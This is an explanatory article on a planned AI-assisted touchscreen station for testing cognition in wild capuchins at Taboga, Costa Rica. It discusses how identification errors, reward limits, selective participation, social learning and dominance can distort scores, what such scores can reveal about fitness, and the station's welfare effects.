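News accounts of the plan do not name a specific memory task. A common choice is delayed matching-to-sample, which *Familiarity, Active Memory And Pressure During A Delayed Matching-To-Sample Task* examines in tufted capuchins. Benítez co-authored the Georgia State study of working memory under pressure in the same species.

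For example, a picture of a leaf appears and the monkey touches it, which shows it has noticed the picture. The screen goes blank for five seconds. Then the leaf appears again beside a star, and the monkey earns food by touching the leaf. The leaf is on the left in some trials and on the right in others.

The researchers would vary the delay. A monkey that is right 95 percent of the time after one second but only 60 percent after 20 seconds has probably forgotten some of the pictures. If it scores 60 percent after both delays, it may not have understood the task.

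The choice of pictures also affects what the task measures. If every trial uses new pictures, the monkey can pick whichever one looks familiar. If the leaf and the star appear in every trial, both are familiar, and the monkey has to remember which one it saw last. So two monkeys given different versions of the task could get the same score using different kinds of memory.

To test long-term memory, the team could teach a monkey which of two pictures earns food and retest it a month later. The monkey would have to go without practice on those pictures in between.

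Interruptions are another problem, especially during long delays. *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees* analysed six years of touchscreen results from six chimpanzees and found that being watched affected their performance. At Taboga, other capuchins will often be watching. The researchers cannot prevent this, but they could use the video to count the monkeys nearby and compare each animal's scores with and without an audience.

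### How a reward limit affects the scores

The reward limit is meant to discourage a dominant monkey from taking over the station, but it can also give less accurate monkeys more practice per session. With a limit of 20 slices, for example, a monkey that is always right would reach the limit after 20 trials, while one that is right half the time would get about 40.

Limiting trials instead would avoid this. The crested macaques in *Familiar and unfamiliar face recognition in crested macaques (Macaca nigra)* could enter and leave a testing unit as they liked, but each could do only 48 trials a day, for dietary reasons. If a macaque left early, the computer saved its session and resumed at the last unfinished trial when the macaque came back. The capuchin team could do the same and use smaller pieces of banana.

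Either limit means that a test takes several visits. In the study of tolerant macaques, each animal did 200 go/no-go trials, which would take five days at 48 a day. The grackles in *Behavioral flexibility and problem solving in an invasive bird* needed an average of 91 trials to reverse a colour preference, and some other bird species needed between 142 and 380. A capuchin might go a week between visits, so a slow reversal could mean that it kept forgetting the new rule.

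Many monkeys may never finish the sequence. Seitz and colleagues began training 14 grackles on a touchscreen. Nine went on to do at least one of the three touchscreen experiments, and none did all three. Those birds lived in aviaries for up to six months, partly so that researchers could test them. The capuchins can leave at any time, and Benítez doesn't plan to keep the screens in the forest permanently.

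A monkey also doesn't have to leave when it reaches its limit. A dominant male that has used up his rewards may stay at the box, or let another monkey touch the screen and then take its banana. The software would label all strangers "unknown", so if they shared one limit, the first stranger could use it up for everyone. With no limit, one stranger could keep eating all day, though the team could prevent this by limiting the total food that the station gives out in a session.

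### What wrong names do to a score

If the software sometimes gives one monkey's name to another, the score under that name is a mixture of both monkeys' results. Let e be the share of trials under a name that really belong to other monkeys. Then

recorded score = (1 − e) × own score + e × others' score

Suppose Pedro's true score is 90 percent and the monkeys mistaken for him average 60 percent. If 3 percent of the trials logged as his belong to other monkeys, his recorded score is 0.97 × 90 + 0.03 × 60, or 89.1 percent. If 20 percent do, it falls to 84 percent.

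Here e equals one minus the precision for that monkey, so it can be much higher for one that seldom visits.

The errors also bring monkeys' scores closer together. Suppose Pio's true score is 60 percent and the software confuses only him and Pedro, so that the same share of the trials under each name belongs to the other monkey. Pio's recorded score would then move from 60 percent toward Pedro's, and Pedro's would move toward Pio's.

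| Share of wrong trials | Pedro's recorded score | Pio's recorded score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 3% | 89.1% | 60.9% | 28.2 points |
| 20% | 84% | 66% | 18 points |

The difference shrinks only slightly at 3 percent, but by two-fifths at 20 percent. If every difference in a study shrank by two-fifths and the other sources of variation stayed the same, researchers would need nearly three times as many monkeys to have the same chance of detecting them, and Taboga may not have that many capuchins willing to take part.

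The software could also create a false result by confusing relatives. If it mixes up two sisters who look alike, their recorded scores will be more similar than their true ones. Researchers comparing relatives with unrelated monkeys might then conclude that the ability runs in families.

If researchers know e and the other monkeys' average, they can calculate a monkey's true score. For Pedro, (84 − 0.20 × 60) / 0.80 gives 90 percent. But this assumes that each monkey performs as usual when the software misidentifies it, which is unlikely if the software then also gives it the wrong test.

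### What wrong names teach a monkey

Suppose Pio is still learning to touch green and leave red alone, while Pedro has moved on to the reversed rule. Pio comes to the screen and the software identifies him as Pedro. He touches green and gets nothing, then touches red and gets banana. The next day the software identifies him correctly and touching green earns banana again, but he may now touch red more often. His record would make him look impulsive or slow to learn, and it wouldn't show that the station had rewarded him for touching red.

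Pio's touches on green count as Pedro's mistakes, so Pedro may have to stay at that level longer than he should. If Pio had been better at the task, his correct answers could have moved Pedro up to a test he was not ready for.

Researchers who find the error on video can move the trials to the right monkey's record, but they can't undo what Pio learned. This matters most for tests of learning and flexibility, in which the monkey's experience is part of what the researchers are measuring, so a few trials under the wrong rule may do more damage than the formula would predict.

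The station can also give the wrong test to a capuchin that has never used it. The monkey might get a reversal task instead of the blue square, earn little food and never return.

### Catching the errors

A high confidence threshold would prevent many of these mistakes. But under the present plan, an unknown monkey gets the blue square and earns food for every touch. If Pio's face were in shadow, the station would reward him for touching whatever appeared when he was supposed to be learning to hold back.

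The station could avoid this by keeping doubtful matches separate from clear strangers. When a match is doubtful, it could show only the start square and wait for a better view of the monkey's face. Touching the square would bring the monkey close to the camera, although a monkey that touched it with its lips might hide part of its face. If the software still could not identify the monkey after a few seconds, the station could give one slice and end the trial without changing any monkey's level.

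The software should also check the monkey's identity before every trial. If another monkey takes over after the tenth trial of a 20-trial visit, a station that checks only at the start will record the last ten trials under the wrong name. Checking before each trial limits the error to, at most, the trial during which the monkeys changed places.

Afterwards, people who know the monkeys can check a random sample of videos from different visits. They should name each monkey before seeing the software's answer, so it doesn't influence them. If they check 50 clips under Pedro's name and find no errors, as many as about 6 percent of all the clips under his name could still plausibly be wrong. If they check 100 and find no errors, that upper limit falls to about 3 percent.

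For 16 monkeys, this would mean 1,600 clips. Naming them would take a little over two hours at five seconds each (an illustrative figure). People's records also need checking, since Emory University calls the first capuchin to use the box Trompudo, while The Star calls him Papi.

The software can also save details that help researchers interpret the answers. The program in *Domain-Specific Cognitive Impairment Reflects Prefrontal Dysfunction in Aged Common Marmosets* recorded where the correct picture was, where the marmoset touched and how long it took. At Taboga, the same details could show whether a monkey always touched one side of the screen. A sudden change in response speed might also be a sign that a different monkey had taken over.

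### When one monkey pushes another aside

Errors that happen during a trial are the hardest to catch. Suppose again that Pio must not touch red and Pedro must touch it. The camera program processes one frame a second, and the station confirms that Pio is at the screen just before a red square appears.

| Time | What happens | What the station records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The red square appears | A trial for Pio |
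| 1.0 second | Pio is still holding back | Pio in view |
| 1.3 seconds | Pedro pushes Pio aside | Nothing |
| 1.6 seconds | Pedro touches the red square | A mistake by Pio |
| 2.0 seconds | Pedro looks for his banana | Pedro in view |

Pio gets a mistake on his record although he was doing the right thing. Pedro also did the right thing under his own rule but gets no food. Checking before the trial did not help, because Pio was there when it began.

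The station could check again after each touch, before it scored the answer. If the faces before and after the touch did not match, or if two monkeys were in view, it would cancel the trial, clear the screen and show the start square. Once Pedro touched the square, it would load his test. This check would delay the reward, since at one frame a second the software might need up to a second to get the next picture. A faster camera program would shorten the wait. The station could instead give the food at once and leave the score open until the software has checked the later frames, but it would then occasionally feed a monkey for the wrong answer.

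The same thing can happen in a memory test. If Pio sees the leaf and Pedro takes over during the delay, Pedro has to choose between two pictures without knowing which one Pio saw. He will be right about half the time, and his guess will count towards Pio's memory score.

Cancelling such trials protects the scores but can introduce another bias. A monkey is more likely to lose its place during a 20-second delay than a one-second delay, and low-ranking monkeys will probably lose theirs most often. Their records would then have fewer of the hardest trials, which could make their memories look better than they are. The station should therefore repeat each cancelled trial later with a new picture and the same delay, and the researchers should report how many trials each monkey lost.

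## What scores from volunteers in a forest can show

Even if the software identified every visiting monkey correctly, the researchers would know only that Pedro scores higher than Pio, not why or whether this benefits Pedro. In The Star, Benítez says "the total end goal" is to link cognition to the problems monkeys face in the forest and, ultimately, to fitness, which is how well an animal survives and reproduces.

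### The records behind each link

Many studies of how primate intelligence evolved compare brain sizes or the average abilities of different species. But *Linking social attention to reproductive state and future reproduction in female monkeys* (2026) explains that if natural selection favours a mental skill, individuals that are better at it should also do better than others in the same population.

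To learn whether drought early in life affects a monkey's cognition, researchers need each monkey's birth date, a record of the rain and fruit in its first months, and a test score. Infants born in the same dry year are all the same age, so if they score badly a few years later, the reason may be their youth rather than the drought. Testing every monkey at the same age would remove this problem. The researchers also need to know which infants died. If the drought killed the weakest, the survivors could score as well as monkeys born in a good year, and the drought would look harmless. A project can count these deaths only if it was recording births and deaths at the time.

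Observers have to follow the tested monkeys to learn whether a good short-term memory helps a monkey find food. They have to note where each monkey goes, how directly it travels, what it eats and who leads, since a monkey with a poor memory can find food by following one with a better memory.

Survival and reproduction take the longest to study, because the researchers have to test the monkeys and then watch them for years. Observers can count a female's infants, but they need DNA to tell which infants a male fathered. A male that disappears may have died or joined a group that nobody follows.

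Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, tested 198 wild grey mouse lemurs, tiny primates from Madagascar, and then tracked their survival by mark-recapture, which uses repeated trapping to estimate how many of the missing animals are alive but uncaught. Lemurs that did better on the cognitive tests lived longer. So did heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones, although the more exploratory lemurs tended to do worse on the tests. Measuring cognition alone would have missed these other links to survival.

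Rochais, Schradin and Pillay (2023), in *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, found that among 143 wild mice, those that were better at solving problems and controlling impulses survived longer. A combined measure of general intelligence was not linked to survival. That is a good reason for the Taboga team to report its tests separately, but making more comparisons also produces more chance findings. Testing four abilities against three outcomes takes 12 comparisons. If these are independent, there is a 46 percent chance that at least one will look significant by luck at the usual 5 percent threshold.

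Most attempts to find links between cognition and fitness fail. *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of 26 species. More than 70 percent of the 211 relationships in those studies were not statistically significant, and significant ones were even rarer after the researchers allowed for other factors.

One reason may be that cognition affects fitness indirectly. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* describes a way to map how mental abilities affect behaviours and how those behaviours affect the number of young. Suppose that memory affects how many infants a capuchin raises only through the food it finds, and that each step has a correlation of 0.4, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between memory and the number of infants is then 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Researchers would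 need about 47 monkeys for an 80 percent chance of detecting either step, but about 300, three times the number of capuchins at the field site, to detect the relation between memory and infants directly. The team therefore has a much better chance of learning whether memory helps monkeys find food than whether it helps them raise more young.

The station supplies only the test scores. Benítez has spent years recording the Taboga monkeys' behaviour and calls and measuring their hormones. Sánchez Vargas told Emory University that the AI method does not replace researchers in the field.

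### Who comes to the screen

Every score comes from a monkey that chose to take part. *How STRANGE are your study animals?* (Webster and Rutz, 2020) proposes a checklist for judging whether such animals differ from the population researchers want to describe. STRANGE stands for seven influences on behaviour, all of which could affect scores at Taboga. The name follows WEIRD, an acronym for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies that supply most volunteers in human psychology.

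| Category | A possible case at Taboga |
|---|---|
| Social background | A low-ranking monkey gives up its place at the screen |
| Trappability and self-selection | Bold or hungry monkeys come more often |
| Rearing history | A monkey spent its infancy in a drought |
| Acclimation and habituation | A monkey still fears the box on its first visits |
| Natural changes in responsiveness | A nursing female needs more food |
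| Genetic make-up | Males have trouble telling red from green |
| Experience | A monkey has already used other testing platforms |

These are a problem only when the animals that take part are unusual in one of these ways and the researchers overlook it. In fact, one of them, an early drought, is something the team wants to study.

Studies differ on whether more assertive or dominant animals are more likely to take part. Morton, Lee and Buchanan-Smith (2013), in *Taking personality selection bias seriously in animal cognition research*, found that more open and less assertive tufted capuchins were more likely to join in. Altschul, Wallace and colleagues (2017), in *Chimpanzee intellect*, offered a touchscreen to 19 chimpanzees at Edinburgh Zoo. Keepers and researchers had earlier rated the 11 that used it as more dominant, more open, more conscientious and less neurotic than the eight that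 did not.

Age and free time also affect which animals take part. In *Individual differences in task participation in wild chacma baboons* (Martina, Cowlishaw and Carter, 2020), young baboons were more likely to touch the coloured paper bags and blue cardboard square that the researchers put out, and baboons already busy with something else were less likely to.

There can also be very few volunteers. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, only 12 of 164 free-ranging macaques took part in the first experiment and seven in the second, where four animals accounted for 96 percent of the successes. About half of the wild vervets tried a touchscreen at least once. *Does trappability and self-selection influence cognitive performance?* reports tests of 85 percent of a population of Australian magpies. The study found nothing that predicted which birds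 took part, but it could not rule out that the missing 15 percent had something in common.

The Taboga team therefore can't correct its scores with a figure from another species, and an uncorrected bias could reverse a result. Suppose 20 monkeys were born in a drought and 20 in a good year, and the drought had no effect, so half of each group would score 80 percent and half 60 percent. If all the good-year monkeys came to the screen but only the better half of the drought-born ones did, the good-year group would average 70 percent and the drought-born group 80 percent, and the drought would appear to have improved cognition. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* gives a similar warning about testing only the most willing animals to save time.

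Webster and Rutz recommend three stages for dealing with this: design, declare and discuss. A better design draws in more animals. Some crows that hesitate to approach a task on the ground will readily use it one metre up, so platform height might also matter to a wary capuchin. *Studying primate cognition in a social setting to improve validity and welfare* (Cronin, Jacobson and colleagues, 2017) describes other methods that had worked. One team scattered four to eight identical puzzle boxes through the ranges of wild vervet groups, and 40 percent of the monkeys used them. Another team left a task out for five hours at a time so that low-ranking chimpanzees could come after the others had eaten their fill, and got data from 79 percent of the animals in two groups.

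The researchers would report the remaining bias by listing which members of each group never came, along with their age, sex and rank. Long-term observers at Taboga already have most of these details, an advantage over sites where nobody knows the monkeys. The researchers should then limit their conclusions to the kind of monkey that took part.

Farrar and Ostojić, in *It's not just the animals that are STRANGE*, agree that unrepresentative samples are probably a major reason results in this field fail to replicate, but they call for a broader and more cautious approach. Even if every member of a group at Taboga took part, for example, the results might still depend on the box, the banana or that year's weather.

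### What a monkey learned by watching

Some capuchins in the 2025 trial had watched groupmates use the box before they first touched it. In *Social tolerance and success-biased social learning underlie the cultural transmission* (2024), Coelho, Garcia-Nisa and colleagues measured how common this is in two groups of wild bearded capuchins in Brazil. They trained one monkey in each group to open a puzzle box that released food when a monkey lifted a flap or pulled a knob. All the others that solved it had first seen another monkey do so. The monkeys opened the box 8,671 times, and at least one groupmate was watching 92 percent of the time.

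Not all the monkeys had the same chance to watch others. In the larger group, 57.5 percent of the monkeys solved the box, compared with 36.7 percent in the smaller group. Agência FAPESP, a Brazilian science news agency, reports that a dominant male in the smaller group kept many others away. Monkeys that had not yet solved the box paid most attention to successful males. *Wild primates copy higher-ranked individuals in a social transmission experiment* reports evidence that wild vervets also learned more from higher-ranked groupmates than from lower-ranked ones. More monkeys may therefore learn to use the screen if a dominant male finds it first than if a timid female does.

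To estimate how much watching helped, Coelho and colleagues used network-based diffusion analysis. In a simplified form, it assumes that

rate of learning = baseline rate × (1 + s × number of solutions watched)

where s is the strength of the social effect. If s is 0.1, a monkey that has watched 20 solutions learns three times as fast as one that has watched none. If s is zero, watching makes no difference. The researchers ask which value best fits the order and timing of the monkeys' first successes.

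Using observations from within one metre, Coelho and colleagues attributed about 72 percent of the learning in the larger group and 84 percent in the smaller one to social transmission. But their estimate of the effect's strength was imprecise. For the larger group, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval was nearly 30 times the lower end. Sixteen monkeys at Taboga would give an even less precise estimate.

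Monkeys also don't always show what they have learned by watching others. In *Personality predicts the propensity for social learning in a wild primate*, boldness and anxiety both affected how wild baboons performed after watching a groupmate solve a task. Alecia Carter, who worked on the study, told the University of Cambridge that shy baboons had the information but were too shy to act on it.

The Taboga researchers could use a second camera to record which monkeys are watching. Coelho and colleagues counted a monkey as an observer if it was within ten metres with its head turned towards the box. Once the station can identify individuals, it could also give each monkey its own pair of pictures. A monkey watching another would still learn that touching the screen brings banana, but not which of its own pictures to choose.

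### Rivals nearby and unequal practice

A monkey can also know the right answer and not give it. *Low-status monkeys "play dumb" when learning in mixed social groups* describes a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys trained to separate on command into high-status and low-status families. The monkeys worked on two colour problems, one with the whole colony together and one with the two groups apart. Monkeys from dominant families did well both times, while subordinate monkeys did well only when the groups were apart, whichever condition came first. The subordinates had learned the colours but didn't use what they knew when the dominant monkeys were present. Fights were rare, so they probably held back of their own accord.

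Low-ranking monkeys may also avoid rivals by coming at other times. *Influences of demographic, seasonal, and social factors on automated touchscreen computer use* describes a large rhesus group that had access to four screens day and night for four years. High-, middle- and low-ranking monkeys used the screens about equally, but tended to use them at different times. The low-ranking monkeys that finished the initial training took about 10.6 months on average, compared with just over six for the others. The difference was not statistically significant. If it is real, the low-ranking monkeys may have learned more slowly or just waited longer for a free screen.

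If a station is open for only a few hours in one place, a low-ranking capuchin has less chance to choose when to use it. Long sessions would help. A cue like the one Cronin and colleagues describe at a zoo might also help. Japanese macaques there learned that the cue meant no more food that day, and when high-ranking macaques saw it, they left the booth and others came in.

Differences in practice are a separate problem. The Edinburgh chimpanzees in the first experiment each completed between 224 and 3,829 trials. The more conscientious ones were more accurate, apparently because they had kept at the task for longer. Once Altschul and colleagues allowed for experience with the task, conscientiousness no longer predicted accuracy.

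At Taboga, researchers could compare monkeys at the same point, such as their hundredth trial. This leaves out any monkey that quit after 60, so they should also compare all the monkeys over the first 50 trials and check whether those that later quit were already doing badly.

### When Pedro outscores Pio

If Pedro, a high-ranking male, picks the right colour 85 percent of the time and Pio, a low-ranking male, picks it 65 percent of the time, Pedro may be the better learner, but several other explanations would also fit these scores.

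| Explanation | Comparison | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Pedro learns better | Both monkeys alone, on new pictures, after equal practice | Pedro still scores higher |
| Pio holds back or hurries near rivals | Pio with and without a dominant monkey nearby | Pio does better without one |
| Pedro has practised more | Both monkeys over the same numbered trials | The gap closes |
| Pedro learned the answers by watching | Pictures that no other monkey uses | The gap closes |
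| Pio is less hungry | Both monkeys early in the day, before much foraging | The gap closes |
| Pio sees the colours less well | Black shapes instead of colours | The gap closes |

The most useful first comparison is between Pio's own trials, because his age, sex, eyesight and upbringing are the same in all of them. Suppose he did 200 trials, and got 85 percent right in the 40 with no dominant monkey nearby and 60 percent right in the other 160, for his overall 65 percent. If Pedro gets 85 percent regardless of which monkeys are nearby, the two know the colours equally well. Pio's 25-point gap over this many trials would be hard to attribute to chance, unless the 40 trials without a dominant monkey all came from one or two visits.

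Even so, Pio's quiet visits may differ in other ways. For example, he might come alone only late in the day, when he is hungrier. Researchers can't separate wild capuchins as was done in the rhesus colony, but on days they pick at random, the station could give Pedro his end-of-session signal early. If Pedro leaves, Pio's quiet trials will fall on random days too, but Pedro may stay beside the box instead.

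When visits don't allow such neat comparisons, Cronin and colleagues recommend mixed-effects models, which estimate several influences at once. For these two monkeys, a simple version would be

log-odds of a correct answer = monkey's own level + a × practice + b × dominant monkey nearby + c × solutions watched

The log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Separate influences can be added together on this scale. In the model, b can differ between monkeys. Pio's would be about −1.3, which corresponds to his drop from 85 to 60 percent, and Pedro's would be zero.

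No model can separate influences that always occur together. If Pio comes only when Pedro is close by, his record holds no information about what he would do alone. The researchers also need to know who outranks whom. Since the ranks at Taboga are clear only at the top, "dominant monkey nearby" may at first have to mean the group's top male or top female.

### When company belongs in the score

Pio's 85 percent is the better estimate of what he has learned. In the forest, however, he usually looks for food with Pedro nearby. If he remembers a fruiting tree but stays away because Pedro is in it, he gets no fruit from it that day. His 60 percent may therefore be the better guide to how well he eats.

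Cronin and colleagues argue for testing primates in their groups because natural selection acts on what animals do, and monkeys do most things with others around. A researcher who measures only solitary performance could correctly conclude that Pio has a good memory, and then be puzzled that it brings him no benefit. Reporting both his solitary and group scores would avoid this. The 25-point difference between them is also worth studying, since some low-ranking monkeys may cope with rivals much better than others.

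Webster and Rutz list a study of starlings in which dominant birds did better on cognitive tests. High rank might improve performance by giving an animal more food and less stress, or clever animals might rise in rank. If cleverness helps a capuchin rise, and rank then brings it more offspring, a researcher who statistically removes the effect of rank also removes part of the benefit of cleverness from the estimate. Records of each monkey's rank before and after the tests would help show which came first.

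### What the station does to the monkeys

In response to concerns about feeding, the team says the monkeys already eat this kind of banana at Taboga. According to The Leakey Foundation, the team also considers the amounts too small to change where the monkeys go. Observers can check this by comparing a group's routes in weeks with and without the station. But even if the amount is trivial for the group, it may matter to a monkey that takes most of it. In the Brazilian experiment, the 34 monkeys that solved the puzzle box did so an average of 255 times each.

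Uneven feeding could also bias the study of fitness. A monkey that scores well earns more banana, and if that food helps it through the dry season, the test itself will have created a link between cognition and survival. The planned reward cap would reduce this effect, and the team could reduce it further by recording how many slices each monkey eats and keeping the totals similar.

Food in one place can also cause fights. Low-ranking rhesus monkeys face a lot of aggression when they feed beside high-ranking ones, although the split colony fought little during its colour tests. The risk at Taboga is greater where two groups' ranges overlap, since meetings between rival groups can be deadly. Putting the station well inside one group's range would be safer. Observers should count fights and threats per hour with and without the station, and close it if the rate is higher when it is there.

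Monkeys may come to expect the food. Benítez has no plans to leave touchscreens in the forest permanently, because she doesn't want entering the forest to feel "like walking into a casino". Short deployments limit how much the monkeys can rely on the station, but a capuchin may still search the platform for weeks after the box has gone. Webster and Rutz note that lifelong participation in experiments can significantly alter an animal's natural behaviour, and CapuchinAI hopes to retest the same monkeys for years. Researchers could check for such changes by comparing regular visitors with groupmates that never use the screen, though the two groups may have differed from the start.

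Many monkeys also touch the screen, some with their lips. An infection could spread between them through saliva, or between groups if the team moves the box. Cleaning the screen between sessions and before every move is an easy precaution.

Testing monkeys within their group has some welfare advantages. Cronin and colleagues point out that separating social primates from their companions can cause stress, which affects learning. Researchers have linked group testing in captivity to lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol and fewer repetitive, abnormal movements. A wild capuchin has less to gain, because it already lives with its group and has plenty to do, but it can leave the test whenever it likes and nobody has to catch it.

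For now, Benítez wants people present whenever the station runs, and she told the New York Times to ask her again in ten years about running it remotely. A person nearby can stop a fight from getting worse by shutting down the screen, or remove a broken part before a monkey bites it. But the monkeys may then associate people with food, the risk that Harrison and colleagues raised. Filling the dispenser before the monkeys arrive and sitting well back from the platform would make that less likely.
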